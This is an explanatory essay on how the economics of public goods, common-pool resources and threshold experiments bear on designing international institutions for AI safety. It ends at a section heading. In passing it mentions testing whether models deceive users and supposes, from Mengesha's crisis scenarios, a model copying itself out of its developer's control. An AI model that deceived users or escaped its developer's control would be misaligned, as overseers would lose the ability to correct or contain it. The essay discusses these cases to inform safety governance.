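# Problem structure and governance design for AI safety

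## What problem structure is and what it is supposed to predict

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether caused by accident, deliberate misuse or systems that escape human control. Some of that harm could cross borders, and no single government has authority over all the companies that build AI or all the people who use it. Governments that want to act together could pool money for safety research, sign a treaty that allows inspectors into data centres, adopt a liability rule under which whoever causes damage abroad pays for it, or settle for a few minimal understandings about what none of them will do. These options differ in cost and in how much trust they require, and it is not obvious which suits AI.

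Scholars of international cooperation hold that some problems are easier to cooperate on than others because of features of the problems themselves, apart from any institution that states set up to deal with them. They call these features problem structure. Many also hold that each structure calls for its own kind of institution. If they are right, working out what kind of problem AI poses could help governments decide what kind of institution to build for it.

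### Regimes, design and effectiveness

A regime is the set of agreed rules, norms and procedures by which states govern one issue, such as trade or the ozone layer. Most scholars cite the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1983 definition of regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". Critics found this vague. Levy, Young and Zuern (1994), in *The Study of International Regimes*, kept most of it but made it easier to apply by separating two features: whether explicit rules exist, and whether the parties expect one another to follow them. They call a regime with both features a classic regime, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is an example. The spheres of influence that the superpowers respected after the Second World War had the shared expectations without the written rules. A regime with written rules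 that nobody expects others to keep is a dead letter regime, which a declaration on AI could become even if governments sign it.

Regimes are also distinct from organisations. In *Whither MEAs?*, a paper on multilateral environmental agreements, von Moltke (2001) uses "organisation" to mean a body with a charter, an office and employees, and says its form should follow from prior decisions about rules and practices. By that standard, a proposal for an international AI agency settles little until its backers say what rules the agency would administer. States are the members of a regime, but the rules often target others, such as the fishers, tanker owners and power plant managers that Levy and colleagues mention. For AI, the nearest counterparts are the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

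Institutional design means the choices states make about who may join a regime, what its rules forbid or require, who checks compliance, what happens to violators, who pays, and how the rules can change. For example, the United Nations is open to nearly all states, while NATO restricts its membership. Levy and colleagues expected regimes with procedures for revising their own rules to learn over time. They expected regimes without such procedures to prove brittle when circumstances changed, but allowed that a static regime could manage a static conflict well enough.

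Effectiveness is harder to define. An agreement may lead governments to pass laws, but the laws may not change what people do. Even if behaviour changes, it may not meet the agreement's standard, and the standard may be too weak to solve the problem. Von Moltke points out that a treaty can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another, which partly explains why evaluations of environmental agreements differ so widely. Here effectiveness means how far a regime changes behaviour or reduces the problem, compared with what would have happened without it.

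The comparison matters because simple before-and-after measurements can understate or overstate a regime's effect. GATT looks weak if we count only the slow removal of non-tariff barriers over the twenty years before 1994, but much stronger when compared with what trade would have looked like without it. Before-and-after measurements can also credit a regime with an improvement that had other causes. States that worry about a problem tend to address it in several ways at once, and Levy and colleagues warn that the regime may have played only a minor part. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the regime, and neither of the methods researchers use to estimate it yields proof. They look for natural experiments, in which the rules changed while most other things stayed the same, or they reconstruct as carefully as they can how events would have gone if the regime had never existed.

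### Rivalry and excludability

Two of the categories in this field come from economics and are defined by two properties of goods. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if somebody can, at a reasonable cost, keep other people from using it. Combining the two properties gives four types of good.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool resource: fish in a lake open to everyone |
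| **Non-rival** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Collective good: street lighting |

The table is useful because the types tend to go wrong in different ways. People who walk under a street lamp get the light whether or not they paid for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Economists call this free riding, and it usually results in too little of the good. Anglers tend to overuse the open lake because each keeps the whole of an extra catch and bears only a small part of the loss to the stock. A television company avoids both problems by cutting off viewers who do not pay, as long as it can afford the equipment.

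"Good" is a technical term here and does not imply a benefit. A severe drought is non-rival and non-excludable, and Young (2007), in *Rights, Rules, and Common Pools*, calls such a thing a public "bad". Some changes in climate harm one region and are welcome in another, so even the label "bad" can depend on who is using it.

Oran Young, a political scientist who has written on regimes since the topic was new, lays out this table mainly to cast doubt on it. Many goods are non-rival only up to a point. An extra driver on a motorway doesn't slow the others until the road fills, and then rivalry sets in quickly. Excludability can change too. By one well-known account, barbed wire made it affordable to fence the Great Plains of North America, and tradable fishing quotas have turned some open fisheries into something close to private property. Excludability also depends on wealth, since a rich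 landowner may be able to afford to keep others out where a poor one cannot. In Young's neatest example, one of two physically identical swimming pools can be a private good and the other a common-pool resource, because the rules for their use differ.

Kaul, Conceição and colleagues reach a similar view from development policy in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*. Sunlight is public because it would be nearly impossible to exclude anyone from it, but societies have moved many other goods back and forth between the public and private domains, and they report that readers most often asked them who decides. Some communities, for instance, had their own institutions that kept knowledge about medicinal plants open to all.

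Despite these objections, the table can still describe a good at a given time, under given rules and technology. The objections more seriously weaken the idea that an analyst can infer a problem's type from its physical nature. If rules help make a pool private or common, an analyst who classifies the pool is also classifying some of its institutions.

### Four categories

The categories that this reference applies to AI are collective goods, common-pool resources, transboundary externalities and value conflicts.

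A collective good, also called a public good, is one that nobody can be kept from using and that does not diminish with use. Disease eradication is an international example, because once the disease is gone, every country is free of it, including those that gave nothing to the campaign.

It is equally hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, but each unit that one user takes leaves less for the others. Examples include fish stocks on the high seas and many groundwater basins. Some writers extend the term to human-made systems such as shared computers, where one user's processing delays other users.

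A transboundary externality arises when activity in one country harms people in another who have no say in it, whether or not the countries hold a resource in common. The long dispute over salt in the Rhine is a standard case. Mines upstream in France discharged salt into the river, which harmed water users in the Netherlands.

A value conflict is a dispute about which goals are right, and it would remain even if the parties agreed on all the facts. Some governments regard whales as a stock to harvest at a sustainable rate. Others hold that killing whales is wrong no matter how many there are, so a better census would not settle the dispute.

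One problem can fall under several of these four categories because they classify different things. Collective goods and common-pool resources are types of good, which the table keeps separate. "Transboundary externality" describes the direction in which harm runs, from those who cause it to those who suffer it, and "value conflict" describes what the parties disagree about. Whales, for example, are a common-pool resource to the whaling nations and the object of a value conflict between those nations and their critics. Overuse of a common pool is also a kind of externality, because anyone who takes from the pool harms the other users, although in this case each user both causes and suffers the harm. The overlap would matter little if the categories were only descriptive, but it becomes awkward when each one is used to recommend a different institution.

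### From public goods to regimes

The older half of this vocabulary dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Paul Samuelson gave the modern economic definition of public goods in 1954, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. The economics of pollution between countries came a little later. *On the Economics of Transnational Environmental Externalities*, a 1975 chapter by d'Arge, suggested that this was because, for most of history, rivers, estuaries and coastal waters absorbed a country's waste before it could affect other countries. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) then showed that communities of users had often managed common-pool resources well under rules they made themselves.

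Political scientists developed regime theory over the same years, but with different concerns. Its founders wanted to convince colleagues who saw only power struggles between states that institutions had effects of their own. They also wanted to know what would happen to the postwar economic order as American dominance declined. Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that existing regimes could outlast the power that created them, because they stabilized expectations, made agreements easier to reach and supplied information that states could not easily get elsewhere. Researchers then turned to differences between issues. In *The politics of international regime formation*, first published in 1989, Young asked why states manage to form regimes for some transboundary problems but fail with others that look much the same. Problem structure was one possible explanation, alongside power, knowledge and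 leadership.

Young also classified environmental problems by where they lie in relation to state borders. International commons are physical or biological systems outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. Shared natural resources extend across the territory of two or more states, such as a river basin or a migrating fish stock. Transboundary externalities arise when activity wholly inside one state affects people in others. The classification fed into a common way of arguing for environmental cooperation. *Stuck In the Mud?*, a study of nation-states, globalization and the environment, cites Young's 1994 work for the need to manage commons and transboundary resources. Young's classification overlaps only partly with the table of goods. An international commons may hold a collective good, such as an intact ozone layer, or a common-pool resource, such as tuna, and the two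 call for different kinds of restraint. Location gives little guidance for AI, because developers train and run their models in buildings on some state's territory.

Value conflicts came into research on problem structure through work on East-West relations in Europe. In 1990, Volker Rittberger and Michael Zürn classified conflicts by what they were about, distinguishing disputes over ends from disputes over means and disputes over goods. Their typology focuses on what the parties want rather than on the thing they are using, which is the focus of the economists' table.

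The economists and the regime theorists worked somewhat apart, and *How regime theory and the economic theory of international environmental cooperation can learn from each other* still treats them as two schools of thought. This separation helps to explain why the field has no agreed list of problem structures. Von Moltke, who thought the concept essential, conceded in 2001 that research had neither a nomenclature nor an analytical framework for it. Mitchell (2006) found much the same in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*. One major comparative study he reviewed used at least sixteen features to describe a problem, another reduced most of the variation to a scale from benign to malign, and a third discussed structure only in its conclusion.

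### The argument in four premises

Although the vocabulary is inconsistent, it is easy to see how problem structure could guide governments in choosing how to govern AI. A funding pool suits a collective good, where the problem is that too few contribute. Inspections suit a common-pool resource, because users will limit their use only if they can see that others are doing the same. A liability rule suits an externality, because it makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. Where the dispute is about values, neither money nor inspections will change what the parties believe is right, and a narrow agreement on what they can all accept may be the most they can get.

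The reasoning depends on four premises:

1. A problem has a structure, and observers can identify it before any institution exists to deal with it.
2. That structure sets the incentives of the parties.
3. Designs that fit those incentives do better than designs that do not.
4. Observers can classify AI safety problems in this way.

The following sections test each of the four premises. Young's swimming pool example is already evidence against a strong version of the claim that structure comes first. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which existing rules and technology have given the problem some definite shape by the time governments negotiate, and negotiators can take that shape as their starting point. The practical argument probably needs only this weaker version. But it implies that a classification can become outdated, and a change in technology may be enough to make that happen.

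Structure predicts incentives less reliably than the pairings above suggest. Two fisheries may both be common-pool resources, but the states around one would willingly limit their catch if they trusted each other, while the states around the other would each gain by cheating even then. The table of goods does not show this difference, which game theory describes more exactly. Compliance also depends on administrative capacity. Levy and colleagues observe that states with weak administrations often cannot comply with a regime even when it is in their interest, so a design that considered only incentives would fail there.

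Von Moltke states the third premise most boldly, calling the "fit" between problem structure and institutions the key determinant of a regime's effectiveness. He rejects the common assumption that the ozone treaties would serve as a model for climate change. Both problems concern the global atmosphere, but he regards the analogy as false because climate measures reach much further into the world economy. The example supports attention to structure but counts against coarse categories such as "global atmospheric problems". It also exposes a risk of circularity, since anyone who judges fit by which regimes succeeded will always find that the successful ones fitted. Evidence for the premise was thin when the idea first spread. Levy and colleagues reported in 1994 that problem structure had helped to explain whether regimes form, but that researchers had made little effort to use it to explain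 what regimes achieve. Later work has also had to deal with what Mitchell calls endogeneity. Structure shapes the design that states choose, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

The history of the word "commons" gives some reason for caution in classifying AI. *The Tragedy of the Diffusion of the Commons Metaphor* criticizes scholars for taking a concept made for one economic problem, how to limit the use of a natural resource so that it lasts, and applying it to matters such as the extinction of species. This turned a question about what people owe to other forms of life into one about economic efficiency. AI safety covers research findings, computing hardware, dangerous capabilities and disagreements over what AI should be for, and using a single label for all of it would risk the same mistake. Classification has a better chance of working on narrower problems, taken one at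 a time.

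## Collective goods and who has to contribute

Published research is the part of AI safety that is closest to a collective good. Once a laboratory releases a method for testing whether a model deceives its users, any government or company can use it. The theory of collective goods predicts that states will spend too little on such research. It also explains why states pay for some collective goods anyway. Whether they do depends on who gains most and how the contributions combine.

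### Why states fund too little

Suppose ten states could each fund safety research. Each unit costs its funder 1 and gives every state, including the funder, a benefit of 0.3. A state deciding alone would pay 1 to get back 0.3, so it funds nothing, even though the ten together would gain 3 from that unit. If all ten fund one unit each, every state pays 1 and receives 3, a net gain of 2. But a state that contributes nothing while the other nine each fund a unit gains 2.7. If all ten states reason this way, none of them funds any research.

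By Samuelson's standard, a group should keep adding units of a public good until the benefit of one more, summed over everyone who enjoys it, no longer exceeds its cost. Olson argues that groups fall short of this because each member compares the whole cost of its own contribution with only its own share of the benefit. If a contribution costs the state making it c and gives each of N states a benefit of b, the states face a prisoner's dilemma with many players whenever bN > c > b, which here is 3 > 1 > 0.3.

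Inside a country, the government solves the problem by taxing people. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that states cannot do the same to one another because no world government can collect the money. States must enforce any agreement themselves, and a threat to punish works only if it is both severe and credible. In the example, nine states could threaten to stop all their funding unless the tenth pays. The threat is severe, because the tenth state would lose 2.7. But the tenth state has little reason to believe it, because each of the nine would lose the 1.7 it gains even when the tenth pays nothing. Two states sharing a lake do not have this difficulty, because each can answer the other's pollution with its own and lose nothing by it. Barrett concludes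 that small groups can supply collective goods more easily, which is mildly encouraging for AI, since few countries host frontier developers.

The example exaggerates free riding. The first steps often cost little, and Barrett expects states to take some of them without any agreement. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, also start from the observation that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. The theory therefore gives us more reason to expect that states will fund too little safety research than that they will fund none.

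### When one state will pay for everyone

Suppose that one of the ten states gains 1.2 from each unit instead of 0.3. It will pay for the research whatever the others do, because it gains 0.2 more than it spends on each unit, and the other nine will benefit without paying. Olson called a group with such a member a privileged group. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine. The United States stood to gain more from a vaccine than it would cost to develop, so the work went ahead there without a treaty, and the rest of the world later used the result.

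A privileged group can still end up with too little of the good. If each further unit of research is worth less than the one before, the large state stops paying once its own gain falls below 1. When its gain is 0.9, the ten states together would still get back nearly three times the cost. This matters less for goods that arrive all at once, such as the knowledge of how to make a vaccine, because a state that wants the good has to pay for the whole of it.

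Sometimes no single state would gain enough from a collective good to pay for it alone, but several states would gain enough to pay for it together. They then have to pool their money, as European states did in 1953 when they set up the particle physics laboratory CERN by treaty. Proposals for a joint international laboratory for AI safety use the same reasoning. Pooling may still fail if the states that would gain are poor. Barrett cites an estimate that only 10% of the world's health research money in 2000 went to the diseases that make up 90% of the disease burden on the poorest people.

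AI may have its own privileged group. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some safety for their own reasons, for instance by enforcing standards that also protect their technological lead. They add that great powers acting separately might provoke one another into a faster race, which would undo part of the benefit. The vaccine record also suggests that a state paying alone will address the risks that worry it most, which may not be the ones AI poses to poorer countries.

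### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The ten-state example assumes that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they often do not. He described two other aggregation rules, or ways that individual contributions combine into the amount everybody enjoys. Under the weakest-link rule the amount equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest. If three states contribute 2, 5 and 9, the amount is 16 when contributions add up, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

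| Rule | Supply from 2, 5 and 9 | Whose extra unit raises it | Design it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | Anyone's | Share the burden and enforce the shares |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only the state giving 2 | Help the weakest contributor |
| Best shot | 9 | Only the state giving 9 | Find a lead funder |

Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* has a chapter on each of three kinds of global public good, which he calls aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts.

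Barrett's main example of a successful aggregate effort is the protection of the ozone layer. A tonne of ozone-destroying chemicals does the same damage wherever a factory releases it, so only the total matters. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased these chemicals out, made it expensive to stay outside by restricting trade with countries that did. From 1990 it also shared the burden by paying developing countries the extra cost of complying. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) objects that the treaty also had an easier task than the climate agreements Barrett compares it with, because industry had cheap substitutes for the chemicals.

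Smallpox is the standard weakest-link case. As long as the virus survived in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett reports that eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world and took about $98 million in international assistance, a return of 459 to 1. Most governments did not need to be forced, because even the last country with smallpox would gain a great deal by eliminating it, since it could then stop vaccinating too. The obstacle was that some poor countries lacked the means and needed help.

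Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. Countries that still had the disease bore two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders. About a third of the outside assistance came from contributions that the World Health Assembly had made compulsory, and Barrett calls the voluntary part miserly. Voluntary contributions were low because a fund to help the weakest country is itself a collective good that follows the sum rule, so every rich country benefits when any other rich country pays into it. Under the weakest-link rule, countries were not tempted to free ride on vaccination, but rich countries were still tempted to free ride on aid.

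Barrett again uses polio to illustrate best-shot goods. A private American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both the Salk and the Sabin vaccines, and one successful effort was enough for the whole world. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* gives a more extreme case, an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 25 years. A single country would find it worthwhile to pay to deflect the asteroid, so the only real doubt is whether engineers could do it.

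Theory predicts the most free riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory, with subjects contributing in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it. Free riding is less attractive under the weakest-link rule because anyone who gives less than the others reduces the amount they themselves receive. Under the best-shot rule, a contribution smaller than the largest one achieves nothing, so it makes sense to give nothing. This does no harm if someone has already contributed enough, but it does when several actors could contribute and each waits for another to go first. Anomaly therefore expects even best-shot goods to be undersupplied without some coordination.

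Real cases often lie between the rules. In a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer described a family of rules that rank contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight. If all the weights are 1, the result is the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the result is the weakest link. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 produce 6.75. An extra unit from the lowest contributor still adds the most, but the other two contributions also raise the total. This describes many safety problems more realistically than the pure weakest link.

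### Which rule fits which part of AI safety

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. Blomquist and colleagues place breakthroughs in this area, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), under the best-shot rule. They infer that funders should concentrate resources on a few key technical problems and make sure that the solutions spread. The sum rule fits better where progress comes from many modest results that build on one another. Funders following that rule would spread money among many laboratories instead of backing one leading laboratory, as they would under the best-shot rule. Because funders cannot know beforehand which effort will turn out best, they have a reason to back several rival approaches even if one success would be enough.

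Researchers need only invent a good evaluation (a test of what a model can do and how it behaves) once, because everybody can use it after it is published. But it protects people only from the systems that somebody tests, and the most dangerous system may be one whose developer skipped the test. Blomquist and colleagues therefore treat shared assessment standards as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation, since developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules.

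Keeping dangerous systems contained is closer to a weakest-link problem. If nine developers secure their most capable models and a tenth does not, the tenth can cause harm everywhere. Blomquist and colleagues infer that every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI should have basic safety capabilities and monitoring. The pure weakest-link rule overstates how much depends on each actor. A country without the computing power to train or run a dangerous model adds almost nothing to the risk, however weak its regulation, and a small lapse by a careful developer does not necessarily cancel everyone else's efforts. One of Hirshleifer's weighted rules, applied only to actors that could build or run such a system, would describe the problem better.

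Smallpox is a poor guide to what states should do about developers with poor safeguards, however. The weakest links in the smallpox campaign were governments that wanted to eliminate the disease but could not afford to. A frontier developer with poor safeguards usually has plenty of money and may have decided that better safeguards would slow it down. Financial help would not change that decision. The last country with smallpox also gained by eliminating it, whereas the last developer without strict safeguards may gain by staying as it is, because all its competitors have accepted constraints that it avoids. Barrett makes the same distinction for diseases. If a country would not eliminate a disease even after all the others had, eradication becomes a prisoner's dilemma and needs enforcement. To choose a design, governments therefore need to know not only that a problem depends on its weakest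 contributor, but also whether that contributor is unable or unwilling to do more.

### What the public-good label can hide

Blomquist and colleagues give the fullest account of AI safety as a global public good. They argue that markets will supply too little safety because a company bears the cost of its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit. They list seven candidates for what the public good actually is, including technical safety, scientific understanding, governance capabilities and human agency, but do not choose among them. They propose a research agenda instead of recommending any specific policy. The paper supports using the collective-goods framework to analyse AI, but it is not evidence that the designs in the table above would work.

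Their most useful distinction is between a core good and the tools for providing it. A world in which AI systems are safe would benefit everybody, and nobody could keep a country from enjoying it. But tools such as computing power and skilled researchers are rival and excludable, and companies can keep research results secret. States may therefore agree that safety is a public good and still find themselves negotiating over private goods or club goods.

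Some of the seven candidates also fit the category poorly. Anomaly criticizes Barrett for describing human rights protection and bans on genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly argues that the concept should cover outcomes that people actually want, whatever their moral views, rather than outcomes they ought to want according to some moral theory. Preventing a catastrophic accident clearly meets this standard, but human agency may not, because governments disagree about how much of it their citizens should have.

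Blomquist and colleagues also worry about who will answer for failures. People now tend to hold the leading developers and their host states responsible for AI safety, so those actors have a clear duty to act. If safety becomes everybody's responsibility, the developers may find it easier to avoid theirs. Equal shares seem fair in the ten-state example because all the states are alike. If two of them had created the danger, equal shares would burden the other eight with a problem they did not cause. Blomquist and colleagues add that developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own growth, as many saw limits on greenhouse gas emissions. They recommend starting with national and regional rules where possible, partly because this keeps responsibility clear. They also warn against negotiating international agreements on measures that a single organization could carry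 out alone.

Their other main concern is that safety research and capability research are hard to separate, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model may help its developer supervise it, but may also help somebody build a more powerful one. Some safety measures also can't be used without advanced capabilities. They consider incident response protocols, content monitoring and shutdown mechanisms fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but consider alignment research and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks too large or difficult for people to check directly) hard to separate. They list evaluation frameworks in both groups, which shows how difficult it is to make the distinction.

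Entanglement changes the incentives both to fund research and to share it. Suppose that a unit of safety research in the ten-state example also improves the funder's own AI products, which is worth another 0.8 to the funder. The funder's private return rises from 0.3 to 1.1, and it will do the research without any agreement. But suppose also that publishing the results would help a rival catch up and leave the funder 0.5 worse off. The funder will then do the research but keep the results to itself, which turns a collective good into a private one. A treaty that only raised money for research would not change that.

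Entangled research will therefore attract money but may not be shared, so Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure. Separable measures such as incident protocols are safer to share but give their funder less private benefit, so they have the stronger claim on public money. Governments would also need to check that the work they fund is safety work, because Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability work as safety work. A burden-sharing agreement that counted such work as a contribution would encourage the practice.

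### Preparing for failure

Preparedness is the capacity to respond when prevention fails. Barrett's reasoning about bioterrorism suggests that states should be fairly willing to pay for some of it. He argues that each country will probably spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because it gets only part of the benefit of preventing an attack and cannot trust all the others to prevent one. A government that doubts whether foreign developers will contain their AI systems has a similar reason to protect its own power grid.

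Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is more pessimistic because he considers a different kind of preparedness. A stockpile protects the country that owns it, but a joint response requires companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments to know beforehand what the others will do. Frontier developers have published policies that state which capabilities would trigger stricter safeguards or a halt to deployment. Mengesha finds that these policies mostly cover prevention within one company and contain little guidance on what everybody else should do if prevention fails. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but does not improve itself, so that nobody is sure how serious the situation is.

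He argues that this shared capacity has the structure of a public good. Its benefits spread across society, while the costs fall on those who must slow development, limit deployment or keep staff and equipment on standby. Companies also have reasons to avoid clear plans. Vague plans preserve their bargaining power with regulators, and precise triggers may go off when nothing is wrong, which damages their credibility.

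Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of crisis scenarios, and each organization would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts. To overcome free riding, the registry could reward good plans with access to public computing resources, eligibility for government contracts or lighter regulation, and organizations could post bonds they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Olson called such rewards selective incentives, because they go only to those who contribute. They are the most convincing part of the proposal, because without them each organization would have to do the work of filing a plan while the benefit was widely shared.

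The proposal remains untested. Mengesha acknowledges that organizations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that a registry might create false confidence. He also regards global coordination as unrealistic while states distrust one another, so he would begin with national registries or agreements between a few partners, with compatible procedures so that they could be joined later. This fits the earlier point about small groups, but it also means that the first participants would be the actors that needed the least persuading.

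### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The discussion so far has assumed that each unit of safety is worth about the same as the last. Some dangers may instead have a threshold, a point beyond which catastrophe follows. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg showed in experiments on climate change that a threshold can make cooperation much easier, but only if people know where it is.

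In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost a further sum. Each student first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding, and then bought chips once.

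Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that the loss was €15. Ten others faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20. Another ten knew the loss but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. The last ten faced both kinds of uncertainty.

| What the group did not know | Average chips bought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
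| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 avoided it |
| Location of the threshold | 77.2 | Catastrophe certain for 9, 93% likely for 1 |
| Both | 79.9 | Catastrophe certain for 7, at least 80% likely for 3 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions roughly in half, even though students facing it proposed higher targets than the others. With a known threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than their pledge.

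The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A student who withholds it when the other nine have contributed theirs saves €6 but loses €15, so contributing is in the student's own interest as well as the group's. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that nature itself enforces the agreement. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range reduces the risk by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 but returns only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the reduced risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays. It returns €2 to the group of ten. These payoffs are almost exactly those in the problem of the ten states and their safety research.

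The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold groups can face and still cooperate. Each chip reduces the risk more when the range is narrower, and with these payoffs an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 500 students in five treatments. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups avoided catastrophe for certain and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 paper's so closely that the two papers probably share those data, so these results should not count as independent confirmation.

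An independent test with a more realistic design found a milder effect. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see whether the others were keeping their promises. Each player started with $40, and everyone in a group would lose 90% of what they had left if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed $119 on average, and groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 contributed $101. Contributions reached $120 in 90% of the groups that knew the threshold and 30% of the groups that didn't.

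Two more sets of groups received a warning halfway through the game that narrowed the range. The success rate rose to only 40% with a range of $84 to $156, and to 70% with a range of $108 to $132. Contributions in the second half of the game also rose significantly with the narrower range, but with ten groups in each treatment, the improvement in the success rate could have been due to chance. Only 20% of the groups that received the narrower range reached $132, the amount that would have guaranteed their safety, even though it required just $22 from each player.

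Mengesha applies the 2014 result to AI and argues that developers who disagree about where unacceptable risk begins will invest too little in precaution. The comparison is reasonable, but he says cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain, and the experiments found this only for location. He also attributes the collapse to doubt about what others will do. Doubt contributes to it, but the arithmetic above shows that a student facing a wide range would lose money on expensive chips even if she fully trusted the others to buy theirs.

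AI looks harder than the laboratory game in several respects. The students knew what range the threshold lay in, but nobody has a similar range for how much safety work would prevent an AI catastrophe, and experts do not agree that there is a single threshold. Students who held back gained only the money they saved, whereas a developer that holds back on safety may also overtake its competitors. Blomquist and colleagues observe that states hesitate to invest in safety when they fear that rivals will spend on offensive capabilities instead.

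Two differences could make cooperation easier for AI developers than for the students. Frontier developers are few, so each one's precautions may reduce the total risk by much more than one student's chip did. The size of the loss also matters, even though uncertainty about it does not. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, cooperation could have survived a range of possible thresholds ten times as wide, about 158 chips. Contributing a fair share would then have been worthwhile even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, as long as the others contributed too. Somebody who believes that an AI catastrophe could kill most people might therefore expect developers to cooperate despite great uncertainty. But the people in charge would have to share that belief and count the loss as their own. In the experiments, everybody accepted the same figure because the experimenters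 announced it.

The experiments probably apply to AI best as a prediction of which precautions people will take. In the 2012 study, when the threshold was uncertain, participants most often bought all ten cheap chips and none of the expensive ones. The AI equivalent would be that most developers publish safety policies and run inexpensive tests, but few delay a profitable model. The thresholds in those policies would not prevent this by themselves, because a company's threshold is not the point at which danger begins, and crossing it brings no automatic penalty.

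Better science could help by narrowing the uncertainty, but in both sets of experiments behaviour changed little until the uncertainty was very narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where the natural penalty is too uncertain to deter, states have to add their own, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions. For AI, that would mean making access to something valuable, such as advanced chips or a large market, conditional on taking part.

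## Common-pool resources and what AI could deplete

Users can deplete a common-pool resource, such as a fish stock, by taking too much of it, whereas published safety research runs short when too few actors pay for it. Several writers on AI governance have borrowed the phrase "tragedy of the commons", which suggests that governments should limit use. Such limits make sense only if somebody's use of AI, or work on it, depletes something that others also need.

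### Why users take too much

Suppose two boats fish the same bay. Each unit of catch earns 12 minus the total number of units the two boats take, because fish get harder to find as the catch grows. If the boats take x and y units, the first earns x(12 − x − y), which is highest when x is half of 12 − y. The same reasoning applies to the second boat, so only when each takes 4 can neither owner earn more by changing their own catch alone. Every unit then earns 4, so each boat earns 16. If the owners agree to take 3 each, every unit earns 6 and each boat earns 18.

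Either owner can do better still by cheating. If one keeps to 3 and the other takes 4, the extra unit earns 5 but lowers the value of the other six units by 1 each. The cheat bears only half of that loss and ends up with 20, while the honest owner drops to 15. The owners therefore need a limit on catches and a way to check that both observe it. Each boat gains when the other fishes less, whereas in the earlier example of the ten states, the others gained when one state did more.

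Outsiders also do more damage to a common-pool resource than to a public good. A state that uses published safety research without paying for it takes nothing from the states that paid. But if a third boat enters the bay while the first two keep to 3 units each, its best catch is also 3, every unit earns 3, and each boat earns 9. If the first two had kept the newcomer out, they would have earned 16 each even without an agreement.

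Many real commons need contributions as well as limits. Farmers who share an irrigation canal have to restrict the water they take, but they also have to clear the canal, and each would prefer to leave that work to the others.

### Hardin, Ostrom and the evidence

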